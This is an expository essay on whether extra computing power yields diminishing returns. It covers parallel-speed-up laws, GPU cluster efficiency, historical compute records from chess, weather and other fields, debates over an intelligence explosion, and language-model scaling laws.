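speed-up = 1 / (s + (1−s)/N)

When a job runs on N processors, the serial part takes as long as before, while the rest takes 1/N of the time. With 1% serial work, 1,000 processors make the job 91 times as fast and 2,000 make it 95 times as fast. The speed-up stays below 100 however many processors are added. The elasticity of speed with respect to the number of processors falls from 0.91 at ten processors to 0.09 at a thousand, so returns diminish much more sharply than under a power law, where the elasticity is constant.

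Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that people rarely buy a larger machine to run the same job. They use a finer grid or simulate a longer period, and the running time stays about the same. In Gustafson's experience, the parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the time for loading programs and other serial tasks does not. If s′ is the serial share of the running time on N processors, a single processor would take s′ + (1−s′)N times as long to do the enlarged job. This ratio, called the scaled speed-up, rises linearly with N.

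| Processors | Speed-up on a fixed job (Amdahl, s = 1%) | Scaled speed-up on a growing job (Gustafson, s′ = 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 990 |
| 2,000 | 95 | 1,980 |

Gustafson's results came from a machine with 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. Three programs, which simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow, achieved scaled speed-ups of between 1,016 and 1,021. The serial part of each program took 0.4% to 0.8% of its running time on a single processor. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200 for jobs of fixed size.

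Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas are consistent. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that they measure the serial share differently. Suppose ten processors spend 60% of their running time on serial work. Gustafson's formula uses that 60% and gives a speed-up of 4.6. Amdahl's formula uses the serial share of a single processor's running time, which is only 13% because the single processor takes much longer to do the parallel work. With 13%, Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6, whereas putting in 60% would give 1.6.

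An AI developer can treat training as a fixed job and use new chips to finish the same run sooner. This shortens the generation time but is subject to Amdahl's limit. Or it can let the job grow by training a larger model in the same time, which uses the chips more efficiently but doesn't shorten the generation time. Under either formula, N chips give at most an N-fold speed-up.

### Speed-ups that are more than proportional

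Engineers sometimes measure superlinear speed-ups, in which N processors finish a job more than N times as fast as one. But a single processor could do the N shares of the work one after another and take at most about N times as long. So when the measured speed-up is larger than N, the single processor must have lacked some other resource, used a worse method or had a fault.

Fast memory is the most common explanation for superlinear (more than proportional) speed-up. Each processor has a small cache, which it can read much faster than main memory. A problem that is too large for one cache may fit into the combined caches of several processors, which then spend less time waiting for data. *Superlinear Speedup in HPC Systems* (Ristov, Prodan and colleagues, 2016) also describes gains from a shared cache, where one processor fetches data that another is about to need. These gains depend heavily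 on the hardware. One matrix-multiplication program had a superlinear speed-up on AMD's Opteron chip but only a sublinear one on Intel's i7.

A search that stops when it finds its target can sometimes speed up by more than the number of processors. Suppose a prize is in one of 100 boxes, and a single processor opens them in order. If the prize is in box 51, the processor needs 51 steps, while two processors starting at boxes 1 and 51 need only one, a speed-up of 51. If the prize is in box 50, both searches take 50 steps, so the second processor gains nothing. Averaged over all the boxes, the search time falls from 50.5 steps to 25.5, a speed-up of 1.98, which is just below linear.

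A poor baseline can also make an ordinary system look superlinear. In *Hadoop Superlinear Scalability* (2015), Gunther, Puglia and Tomasette found this when they investigated software engineers' claims of superlinear speed-up. Hadoop is software that spreads large data-processing jobs over many computers, or nodes. The researchers used it to sort 100 gigabytes of random data on clusters rented from Amazon. On nodes with a large memory and a single disk, the first speed-ups they measured were all linear or superlinear.

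They fitted the results to a formula that Gunther had developed earlier, the Universal Scalability Law:

speed-up = N / (1 + σ(N−1) + κN(N−1))

The coefficient σ measures contention, the time spent waiting for shared resources. The coefficient κ measures the time spent keeping data consistent between every pair of nodes, which grows with the square of the number of nodes. If κ is zero, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law. If κ is above zero, the speed-up eventually peaks, after which adding nodes slows the job down.

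For the Hadoop cluster, σ was slightly negative, as if each new node added hidden extra capacity. But κ was positive, so the formula predicted that the speed-up would fall below linear at about 65 nodes. More measurements moved this point to 99 nodes and confirmed that the curve turned down.

The apparent extra capacity came from a problem with the single-node runs. One node had to write all the data through one disk. When the disk fell behind, the software treated the delayed writes as failures and restarted whole tasks, as many as four times in a run. This lengthened the single-node time, the baseline for every speed-up. In larger clusters each disk had less to write, so the problem faded. When Gunther and colleagues switched to nodes with four disks each, the speed-ups were linear or sublinear. They compare superlinear scaling to a perpetual motion machine because both have a flaw that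 is hard to find.

Some systems do gain more than proportional speed when engineers divide the work well. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Köppeler, Pacut and colleagues (2026) redesigned the part of Linux that checks network traffic against firewall rules. Their version sends similar traffic to the same processor core, and each core moves the rules it uses most to the top of its list. With k cores, each core handles only 1/k of the rules, so its searches can be up to k times shorter. Because k cores are also working at once, the total speed-up can approach k². On real firewall records, 32 cores running the new method were 220 times as fast as one core running the unmodified method, so part of the gain comes from the better method.

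Köppeler and colleagues describe superlinear growth as "always transient". In the ideal case, their speed-up on k cores follows Amdahl's formula with k replaced by k². With 1% serial work, ten cores are 50 times as fast as one, but 100 cores are only 99 times as fast, slightly below linear. Once a core's list contains a single rule, further division can't shorten it. The cache effect also ends once all the data fit in the cache. *Maximum Performance for Matrix Matrix Multiplication* cites an experiment in which the speed-up of matrix multiplication was superlinear on 16 processors but not on 32 or 64.

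### Large clusters for training AI

Developers train large AI models on thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs). In the simplest arrangement, every GPU has a copy of the model and processes part of a batch of text. The GPUs then combine their results, update the model and start on the next batch. A model too large for one GPU must be split among several, which requires more communication. Data can travel while the GPUs calculate, so communication slows training only when it takes longer than the calculation.

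In *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training*, Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on up to 2,048 Nvidia H100 GPUs, using a common method that stores a piece of the model on each GPU. When the batch grew with the cluster, clusters of more than 128 GPUs could no longer do all their communication while computing, so GPUs had to wait for data. Between 128 and 2,048 GPUs, throughput per GPU fell by 37%, so 16 times the chips did about ten times the work. Power use per GPU fell by only 6%, because chips waiting for data draw almost as much power as busy ones.

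The losses were larger when the batch stayed the same size. With a batch of only 32 examples, going from 16 to 256 GPUs cut utilisation (the share of the chips' theoretical speed that goes into useful work) from 40% to below 15%, so using 16 times as many GPUs increased speed less than sixfold.

Better software can recover much of this 37% loss. On 2,048 GPUs, Fernandez and colleagues raised throughput 53% by also splitting individual matrix calculations among small groups of GPUs. Recovering all of the loss would take a 59% increase.

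More recent clusters have lost less. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, reports 80% efficiency on 4,096 GPUs with a fixed batch of 16.8 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), on a family of Portuguese models, reports that 16 times the hardware gave 13.96 times the speed. The largest measurements are in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (November 2026). When the batch grew with the cluster, throughput per GPU on 12,288 GPUs was 98.2% of that on 4,096. With a fixed batch, doubling the cluster from 6,144 to 12,288 GPUs made it 1.83 times as fast.

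The last column of the table gives the average elasticity over each range, calculated from these results.

| Measurement | GPUs | Batch | Efficiency kept | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez and colleagues | 128 to 2,048 | Grows | 63% | 0.83 |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 16 to 256 | Fixed, very small | Under 38% | Under 0.65 |
| *Apertus* | 32 to 4,096 | Fixed | 80% | 0.95 |
| *Tucano 2 Cool* | 16 to 256 | Not stated | 87% | 0.95 |
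| *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* | 4,096 to 12,288 | Grows | 98% | 0.98 |
| *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* | 6,144 to 12,288 | Fixed | 92% | 0.87 |

The models, chips and networks differ, so the table can't show how much of the improvement since 2024 is due to better software. It does show that speedups on well-run clusters are sublinear but fairly close to linear. One intermediate result, at 8,192 GPUs, was 100.5% of linear, but the extra half a percent could easily be noise.

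Throughput also counts all calculations equally, however useful they are. A batch can become so large that adding more examples barely improves each update of the model. If a cluster relies on ever larger batches, its training speed will then increase less than its throughput.

Data movement is one reason to expect a limit at much larger sizes. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled three-month training runs on clusters far larger than anyone could test. In their model, extra H100 GPUs bring nearly proportional gains until a run exceeds about 2×10^28 arithmetic operations (FLOP), roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time. Beyond that size, utilisation falls below 80% of what one GPU can sustain.

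Delays set a harder limit, as in Amdahl's argument, because each batch must wait for the one before it, and within a batch, each layer of the model must wait for the previous layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that every matrix calculation takes at least nine millionths of a second, however many GPUs share it. A model with 100 blocks of layers then needs at least 3.6 thousandths of a second per batch, so at most about two billion batches fit in three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the largest possible run is about 2×10^31 FLOP. The limit would rise if much larger batches turned out to work or if models could have fewer, wider layers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also stress that their estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

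Their model leaves out hardware failures, and the throughput measurements provide little evidence about them. Fernandez and colleagues timed only 50 training steps per experiment, and *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* reports median speeds, which a rare stoppage would hardly affect. *Apertus* describes keeping spare nodes ready to replace broken ones and automating fault detection, but does not report how much time was lost to failures.

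Failures could take up a larger share of a cluster's time as it grows. Suppose each GPU fails once in five years on average, and every failure stops the whole cluster for ten minutes. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have a failure every 4.4 hours and lose about 4% of its time. A cluster of 100,000 would have one every 26 minutes and lose nearly 40%, unless engineers found a way to restart faster or keep the other GPUs working. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures to be difficult but probably manageable even with a million GPUs.

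### Better chips and cheaper calculations

All of these losses come from making many chips work on one job. A developer with 12,288 GPUs could instead run two separate jobs on 6,144 GPUs each and get twice as much done as with one 6,144-GPU job. Work such as running many copies of a finished model, or many small experiments, can be divided this way, so the number of calculations grows almost in proportion to the hardware.

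Faster chips, unlike additional chips, also speed up serial work, and Chalmers's speed explosion relies on this. But a chip can use its extra speed only if data reaches it fast enough. Between Nvidia's A100 and its successor, the H100, peak calculation speed more than tripled, while the speed of memory and of connections between neighbouring GPUs rose by only half. Fernandez and colleagues found that utilisation fell from 60% to 41% on the same training task, so the newer chip did a little over twice as much useful work in the same time. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, scaling stops being nearly linear at a slightly smaller training run on H100 clusters than on A100 clusters.

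Calculations per dollar can rise for reasons unrelated to a computer's size. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, estimated that performance per dollar, after inflation, had grown by 30% to 35% a year for a century, or a doubling about every two and a half years. The later *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* puts the total gain in performance since manual calculation at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the measure. Machines of a given size became cheaper and faster largely through Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That doubling is a return on research effort, whereas Grosch's law compared large and small computers on sale in the same year.

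Some economies of scale remain, which Shape of Code attributes to bulk discounts and to fixed costs spread over more machines. They can make speed grow faster than spending even when it doesn't grow faster than the number of chips. Suppose a developer doubles its cluster, gets 1.83 times the speed, and pays 10% less per chip because the order is larger. It spends 1.8 times as much, so calculations per dollar rise by nearly 2%. The gain lasts only as long as larger orders keep bringing larger discounts.

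## Long records of computing power and results: chess, Go, weather and proteins

Extra calculations help the feedback loop only if they improve a system's results. The longest records of this effect come from fields that have used computers for decades. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) presents data from chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In all five, steady gains took exponentially more computing power. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper cites this as evidence that intelligence grows sublinearly with hardware.

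### Five fields

The chess data run from 1957 to 2019. Ratings come from games against people until 2006, and after that from the World Computer Chess Championship. The Go data start in 1990, and the researchers inferred each program's rating from its human opponents' ranks and the number of handicap stones. The weather data are temperature forecasts by NOAA, the US weather agency. The average error in its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. The protein scores come from CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins. The oil data cover exploratory offshore wells drilled by BP.

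| Field | Computing power | Result | Data points | Change per tenfold computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions examined per second | Elo rating | 31 | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Calculations per second | Elo rating | 104 | +246 points | 49% |
| Weather, three days ahead | Capacity of NOAA's computers | Average temperature error | 22 | −0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | Total calculation used | Similarity to the real shape, 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
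| Oil exploration | Capacity of BP's computers | Share of wells that were not dry | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

A thousandfold increase in computing power added about 726 Elo points in chess and made three-day temperature forecasts one degree more accurate. A further gain of the same size required another thousandfold increase. Results still improved steadily because computing power grew fast, by 38% a year in chess and 95% in Go.

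The structure of the problems partly explains this. A chess program looks ahead through a branching tree of moves. If each player has ten options per turn, looking four turns ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means checking a million. In weather models, doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation.

The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in results a straight line explains when computing power is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The share ranges from 49% to 94% overall, and from 73% to 92% for weather forecasts four to seven days ahead. Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for half or more of all improvement. But algorithms also improved over the same decades, and this method attributes the effects of anything that rose alongside computing power to computing power itself. They acknowledge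 that their figures include "implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it".

Thompson and colleagues argue that the link is causal because engineers test it directly. NOAA, for example, runs a forecasting model for longer than usual to see whether a faster computer would improve the forecast. Thompson and colleagues also tried a stricter statistical test, which removes the shared trend by comparing the change from each data point to the next. The chess slope fell from 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power to 93, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. The Go result was more robust, with a slope of 209 points, while for weather only the three-day forecasts still had a clear link. The test is harsh because programmers need time to exploit new hardware, but it leaves the true chess slope uncertain. The engineers of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the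 world champion Garry Kasparov, had estimated the slope at 200 points.

The protein and oil figures are weaker. About 200 papers on protein folding yielded usable data on computing power for only five systems. In a cleaner experiment, described in an appendix, the Rosetta@home project ran the same kind of prediction with more computation. The appendix's results table lists gains of 0.3 to 0.8 points per tenfold increase in computation, although the gains appear in the text as 3% to 8%. If the table is right, most of the 6.7 points in the historical record came from better methods that arrived at the same time as larger computers.

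BP's slope of 43 percentage points comes from separating two large trends that nearly cancel. The company's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At that slope, this growth alone would add more than 200 points to the drilling success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. The estimate works only with the added assumption that drilling got harder as the easy sites ran out, lowering the success rate by 14 points a year.

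Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, which economists assume more often than logarithmic returns. The exponents ranged from 0.02 for seven-day forecasts to 0.11 for BP's wells, and the fits were about as close as the logarithmic ones, so we can't tell from these records whether returns are logarithmic or follow a very shallow power law. The difference hardly matters in practice, because with an exponent of 0.05, doubling the result takes a million times the computing power. Neither form can hold forever in a field with a limit. If the weather slope continued, nine more tenfold increases in computing power would bring the three-day error to zero, which is hardly possible because tiny differences in today's weather grow into large ones within days.

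### Felten's argument from chess

Edward Felten applied the chess record to the intelligence explosion in posts on the Princeton CITP blog in January 2018. The ratings of the best programs had risen almost linearly for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten asked whether designing machines might be similar, with exponential gains in a machine's intelligence bringing only linear gains in its ability to design other machines. If so, intelligence, A, would follow the equation dA/dt = log A and grow barely faster than linearly, and Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow would be false.

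Felten admits that nobody can be sure whether machine design is like this, but he finds it very plausible, given results in complexity theory about hard problems. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion.

Felten's analogy assumes that intelligence corresponds to the input in the chess record, which is hardware and algorithms, rather than to the output, which is a rating. If intelligence is more like a rating, which already rises with the logarithm of computing power, the chess record gives no reason to take the logarithm a second time.

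### What an Elo rating measures

Readers of Felten's posts objected that a linear gain in Elo is really an exponential gain in quality. The rating formula bears them out, at least for one natural meaning of quality. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected share of the points, counting a draw as half a point, is:

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If we define a player's strength as γ = 10^(R/400), the formula becomes γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), so a player with twice an opponent's strength scores twice as many points. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a lottery in which each player holds a number of tickets equal to their strength. A 400-point rating lead means ten times as many tickets.

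Suppose each doubling of compute adds s points to a program's rating. Each doubling then multiplies its strength by 10^(s/400). If strength is proportional to compute raised to a power α, each doubling also multiplies it by 2^α. Setting these equal gives:

α = (s/400) × log₂10 ≈ s/120

Returns measured by strength are therefore sublinear if each doubling of compute adds fewer than 120 Elo points (400 per tenfold increase) and superlinear if it adds more. In either case, a chart of Elo against the logarithm of compute is a straight line.

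Playing strength grew faster than training compute in Andy Jones's experiments in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained programs on Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board, using the method of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learns games by playing against itself. On boards from 3×3 to 9×9, the best ratings rose in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Neumann and Gros calculate in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) that this means playing strength grew as compute to the power of about 1.3. Jones's own rule of thumb, that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games, would make the exponent 1.

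Neumann and Gros ran similar experiments on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five in a row on a board whose quarters rotate. They trained networks of many sizes, six times each, and played the resulting programs against one another. The exponent on training compute was 0.55 for both games. They don't know why Hex is so different, but suggest the type of game or the shape of the networks might explain it.

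| Record | Elo per tenfold compute | Elo per doubling | Exponent for strength | Expected score with double the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Deep Blue engineers | 200 | 60 | 0.50 | 59% |
| Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros | 220 | 66 | 0.55 | 59% |
| Chess, Thompson and colleagues | 242 | 73 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Go, Thompson and colleagues | 246 | 74 | 0.62 | 60% |
| Hex, Andy Jones | 520 | 157 | 1.3 | 71% |

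The chess and Go rows cover the computers that programs ran on during games, and the other two cover training, so the rows are only roughly comparable. On this scale, chess still has diminishing returns, but strength follows a power law with an exponent around 0.6, which grows much faster than a logarithm. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs gained an average of 37.6 Elo points a year. Their strength therefore grew by about 24% a year, while their computing power grew by 38%.

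The same paper reports an exponent of 0.05 for chess, calculated by treating the Elo rating itself as the quantity of skill. This exponent has little meaning because Elo has no natural zero. Adding 2,000 points to every rating would not change any prediction about who beats whom, but it would halve the elasticity for a program rated 2,000.

### Which scale to use

Felten answered the objection in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He accepted that either scale was possible but considered Elo more natural, because chess officials adopted it long before anyone argued about AI and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. A reader replied that players can only be ordered from worse to better, and that any number attached to that order is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably correct for chess, but said many other AI tasks have a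 clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images.

The relevant measure for the feedback loop is how much a system speeds up the arrival of its successor, and neither Elo nor strength measures that. Chess officials' customary use of Elo is a weak reason to use it here, because they need convenient classes for sorting human players.

Fogelson and colleagues similarly warn against using a single measure to judge whether cheap and expensive AI systems are converging or diverging, without asking what people value about the skill. On a scale of playing strength, a developer with faster-growing compute can keep pulling ahead. But a program's share of wins against people can't go above 100%, and even a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion.

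Changing the scale makes less difference for weather. We can measure forecasts by how many days ahead they reach at a given accuracy, instead of in degrees. According to the straight lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted, a five-day forecast needs about 700 times as much computing power as a three-day forecast to be equally accurate. Returns are roughly logarithmic on this scale too, so Felten's pattern of linear gains from exponential inputs fits weather better than it fits chess.

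Performance can have a ceiling whether it is measured in Elo or in strength. Felten gives the example of a chess player who makes a mistake in 1% of positions, in games of 50 moves. That player makes about one mistake every two games, so it plays about half its games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, it would draw those games and score at least 25% overall, which puts it within 200 Elo points of perfection. Research by Ken Regan put the rating of perfect play at about 3,600, and Felten expected chess programs to level off within a few years. Neumann and Gros observed such a plateau in Connect Four, where they could check their programs against a perfect player. A plateau near a ceiling is weak evidence about returns in fields that are still far from one.

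### Chollet on the progress of science

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, argues in his 2012 essay *The Singularity is not coming* that science progresses linearly, even though new research builds on old results and the number of scientists grows exponentially. By the same reasoning, a self-improving AI would soon stagnate unless it received exponentially more computing resources, and even then it might progress only linearly.

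Chollet returned to the subject in a 2017 essay on the impossibility of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000, and that mathematics is not moving much faster than in 1920. He argued that as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields. He also argued that when one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks, so feedback loops in practice lead to linear or S-shaped growth.

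Yudkowsky replies point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*. He rejects the general claim about feedback loops because world economic output has grown exponentially for a long time. Every input the economy needed must have kept pace, or people must have found a way around it. He broadly agrees with Chollet about recent science, but he blames human institutions and brains. Every human scientist is born knowing nothing, whereas an AI could copy what another AI has learned.

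His main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that started with no human games and surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge after three days of playing against itself. He sees no strong reason why a more general AI couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning.

Economic growth refutes the claim that complex systems can't grow exponentially. It is weaker evidence that research can speed up by itself, because the population and the number of researchers also grew. AlphaGo Zero had exact rules and an instant, automatic result for every game, which few research problems offer. Chollet's evidence, like the evidence from chess, depends on the choice of scale. Saying that two half-centuries of physics brought equal progress requires a scale for discoveries, and a scale that counts relativity as about one unit and the next great theory as another may already be logarithmic.

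Chollet and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much it would help to think faster. Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines speeding up AI researchers a thousandfold, without letting them run new experiments in physics or biology, and guesses that progress might become 50 times as fast. He thinks a thousandfold increase in processor speed alone would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most. These guesses imply average elasticities of 0.57 and at most 0.23, so even Yudkowsky expects each input on its own to have diminishing returns. Chollet's condition for continued progress, exponentially growing computing resources, is easier to meet if better software can supply part of the growth in effective compute.

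### The argument from computational complexity

The technologist Ramez Naam gives a stronger version of Felten's appeal to complexity theory. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a machine only √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70% of the AI's own intelligence. The writer Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that this can't be right as it stands, because the AI could copy itself to get an equally intelligent machine. Naam's model also holds computing resources fixed, while a capable AI would look for more.

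Gwern's broader reply is that complexity theory describes how the computation needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger, usually for exact solutions in the worst case. In practice, an approximate solution or a method that works on typical cases is often enough. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. Solvers have found the exact answer for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible, even though the theory suggests that large cases are hopeless.

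The theory also leaves out constant factors, meaning how fast a particular program runs on a particular machine. Better code and specialised chips can make a program many times faster, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. If a problem is exponentially hard, such a speed-up adds only a few more steps. In the chess example with ten options per turn, a thousandfold speed-up lets a program look three turns further ahead.

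But a few more steps can greatly improve a program's odds of winning. At the historical slope, a thousandfold increase in computing power made a chess program about a 65-to-1 favorite over its earlier version. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2,882, with the 2016 program Komodo, rated 3,358. Those ratings imply that Komodo would win about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches, if no game were drawn.

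This part of the reply is most convincing for contests, where being slightly better can mean winning nearly everything. A company that forecasts markets or plans deliveries a little better than its rivals may take most of the business. Designing a successor involves no opponent, so a small advantage would matter mainly if it compounded over many rounds, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

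### From games to research

In all these records, people designed the next system. A chess program rated 3,500 was no better at writing chess programs than one rated 2,000, so its greater skill did not speed up the development of its successor. The records therefore provide evidence about how more calculation affects performance, but almost none about how better performance affects the speed of improvement.

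A chess program can use extra computing power only to analyze its next move more deeply, but a laboratory with ten times the compute could run ten times as many AI researchers on different problems. The strengths of chess players don't add up in this way when they play as a team. Yudkowsky mentions a game in which Kasparov, playing alone, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. The λ in the economist Charles Jones's law represents how well AI researchers would combine their work, and it can't be estimated from chess ratings.

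Felten himself raises a further difference in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*. He models a task such as recognising faces, where each right answer has a fixed value. AI adds nothing while people are still better, then a lot within a short time, then very little as its errors approach zero. He concedes that the model is too simple, because a better solution to one task may make other tasks easier and multiply the gain. This omission matters more for research than for chess, because research consists largely of tasks whose results help with other tasks.

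Finally, the records measure returns to better hardware, but a feedback loop through software depends on returns to better programs. Thompson and colleagues mention one experiment that separates the two. It found that a modern chess program on a single 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, several years before Deep Blue reached that level with far more computing power.

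## Scaling experiments on language models

Historical records such as those for chess mix the effect of larger computers with the effect of better programs. In scaling experiments, researchers separate the two by training many AI models with the same method, changing only the size of the model, the amount of data or the compute, and measuring how much the results improve. Most arguments about diminishing returns in modern AI start from such experiments on language models.

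### From prediction errors to a power law

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 corresponds to about 14%.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues then measured each model's loss on text they had kept out of the training. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the lowest loss for each amount of compute fell close to a straight line, which means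 a power law:

L = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a fitted constant. Loss also followed power laws in the number of parameters and the number of tokens, while the network's shape had little effect. Developers forecast a larger model's loss by extending the line. Kaplan and colleagues found no bend in the line, but warned that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

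With an exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, since 10^−0.05 is 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

### The Hoffmann law and its refit

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a given amount of compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with up to 16 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Each budget has a best model size, because a model that is too small can't make full use of the text and one that is too large sees too little of it.

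"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, both should be about 3.2 times as large, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times the data. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took as much compute as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but used far less text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, over 7 points more than Gopher, and needed much less compute to run.

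Hoffmann and colleagues partly attribute the earlier advice to a training schedule that did not suit shorter runs. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines another difference between the two studies. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers, out of their counts of parameters and compute. These layers make up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one.

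The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues was to fit a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which more compute can remove.

The formula's form has lasted better than its first set of coefficients. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding in the published exponents had made matters worse. The stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new fit is:

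L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The revised coefficients imply about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the original coefficients implied about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues later found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but that the choice of count hardly affects the results.

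Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If a developer splits compute between N and D to minimize loss, both reducible terms of the loss shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the refitted values of α and β, αβ/(α+β) is 0.178.

| Law | What shrinks | Exponent | Cut from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
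|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.050 | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original fit | Reducible loss | 0.155 | 30% | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | Reducible loss | 0.178 | 34% | 49 times |

The answers differ so much mainly because the Kaplan law has no floor on loss. In the refitted formula, Chinchilla's loss is 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible part by 34%, to 0.10, but the total loss by less than 3%. No amount of compute could halve the total, because the floor is 1.82. The two laws roughly agree only for small models. At around 10^20 operations, a scale that Kaplan and colleagues tested, the total loss in the refitted formula falls about as steeply as their line.

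### Reinforcement learning

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers now spend a growing amount of compute on reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The usual measure is the share of problems the model solves. This can't go above 100%, so Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

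R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^b)

R₀ is the score at the start, and R_max is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and b sets the steepness. In the largest of these experiments, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

With the best method, b was about 2 and the ceiling for a model with 8 billion parameters was 61%. When b is 2, nine times the compute takes a model from a tenth of its total gain to nine tenths, and further compute can add only the last tenth. But in one test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling itself from 52% to 61%. A larger model also beat the 8-billion-parameter model's score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

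Many runs end well before the ceiling, and the middle of an S-curve looks straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Meta reports such a straight line for one of its commercial models in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), though it measured training in steps rather than compute. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-curve to two runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, and could hardly tell which fitted better. When they continued the runs to nearly twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted.

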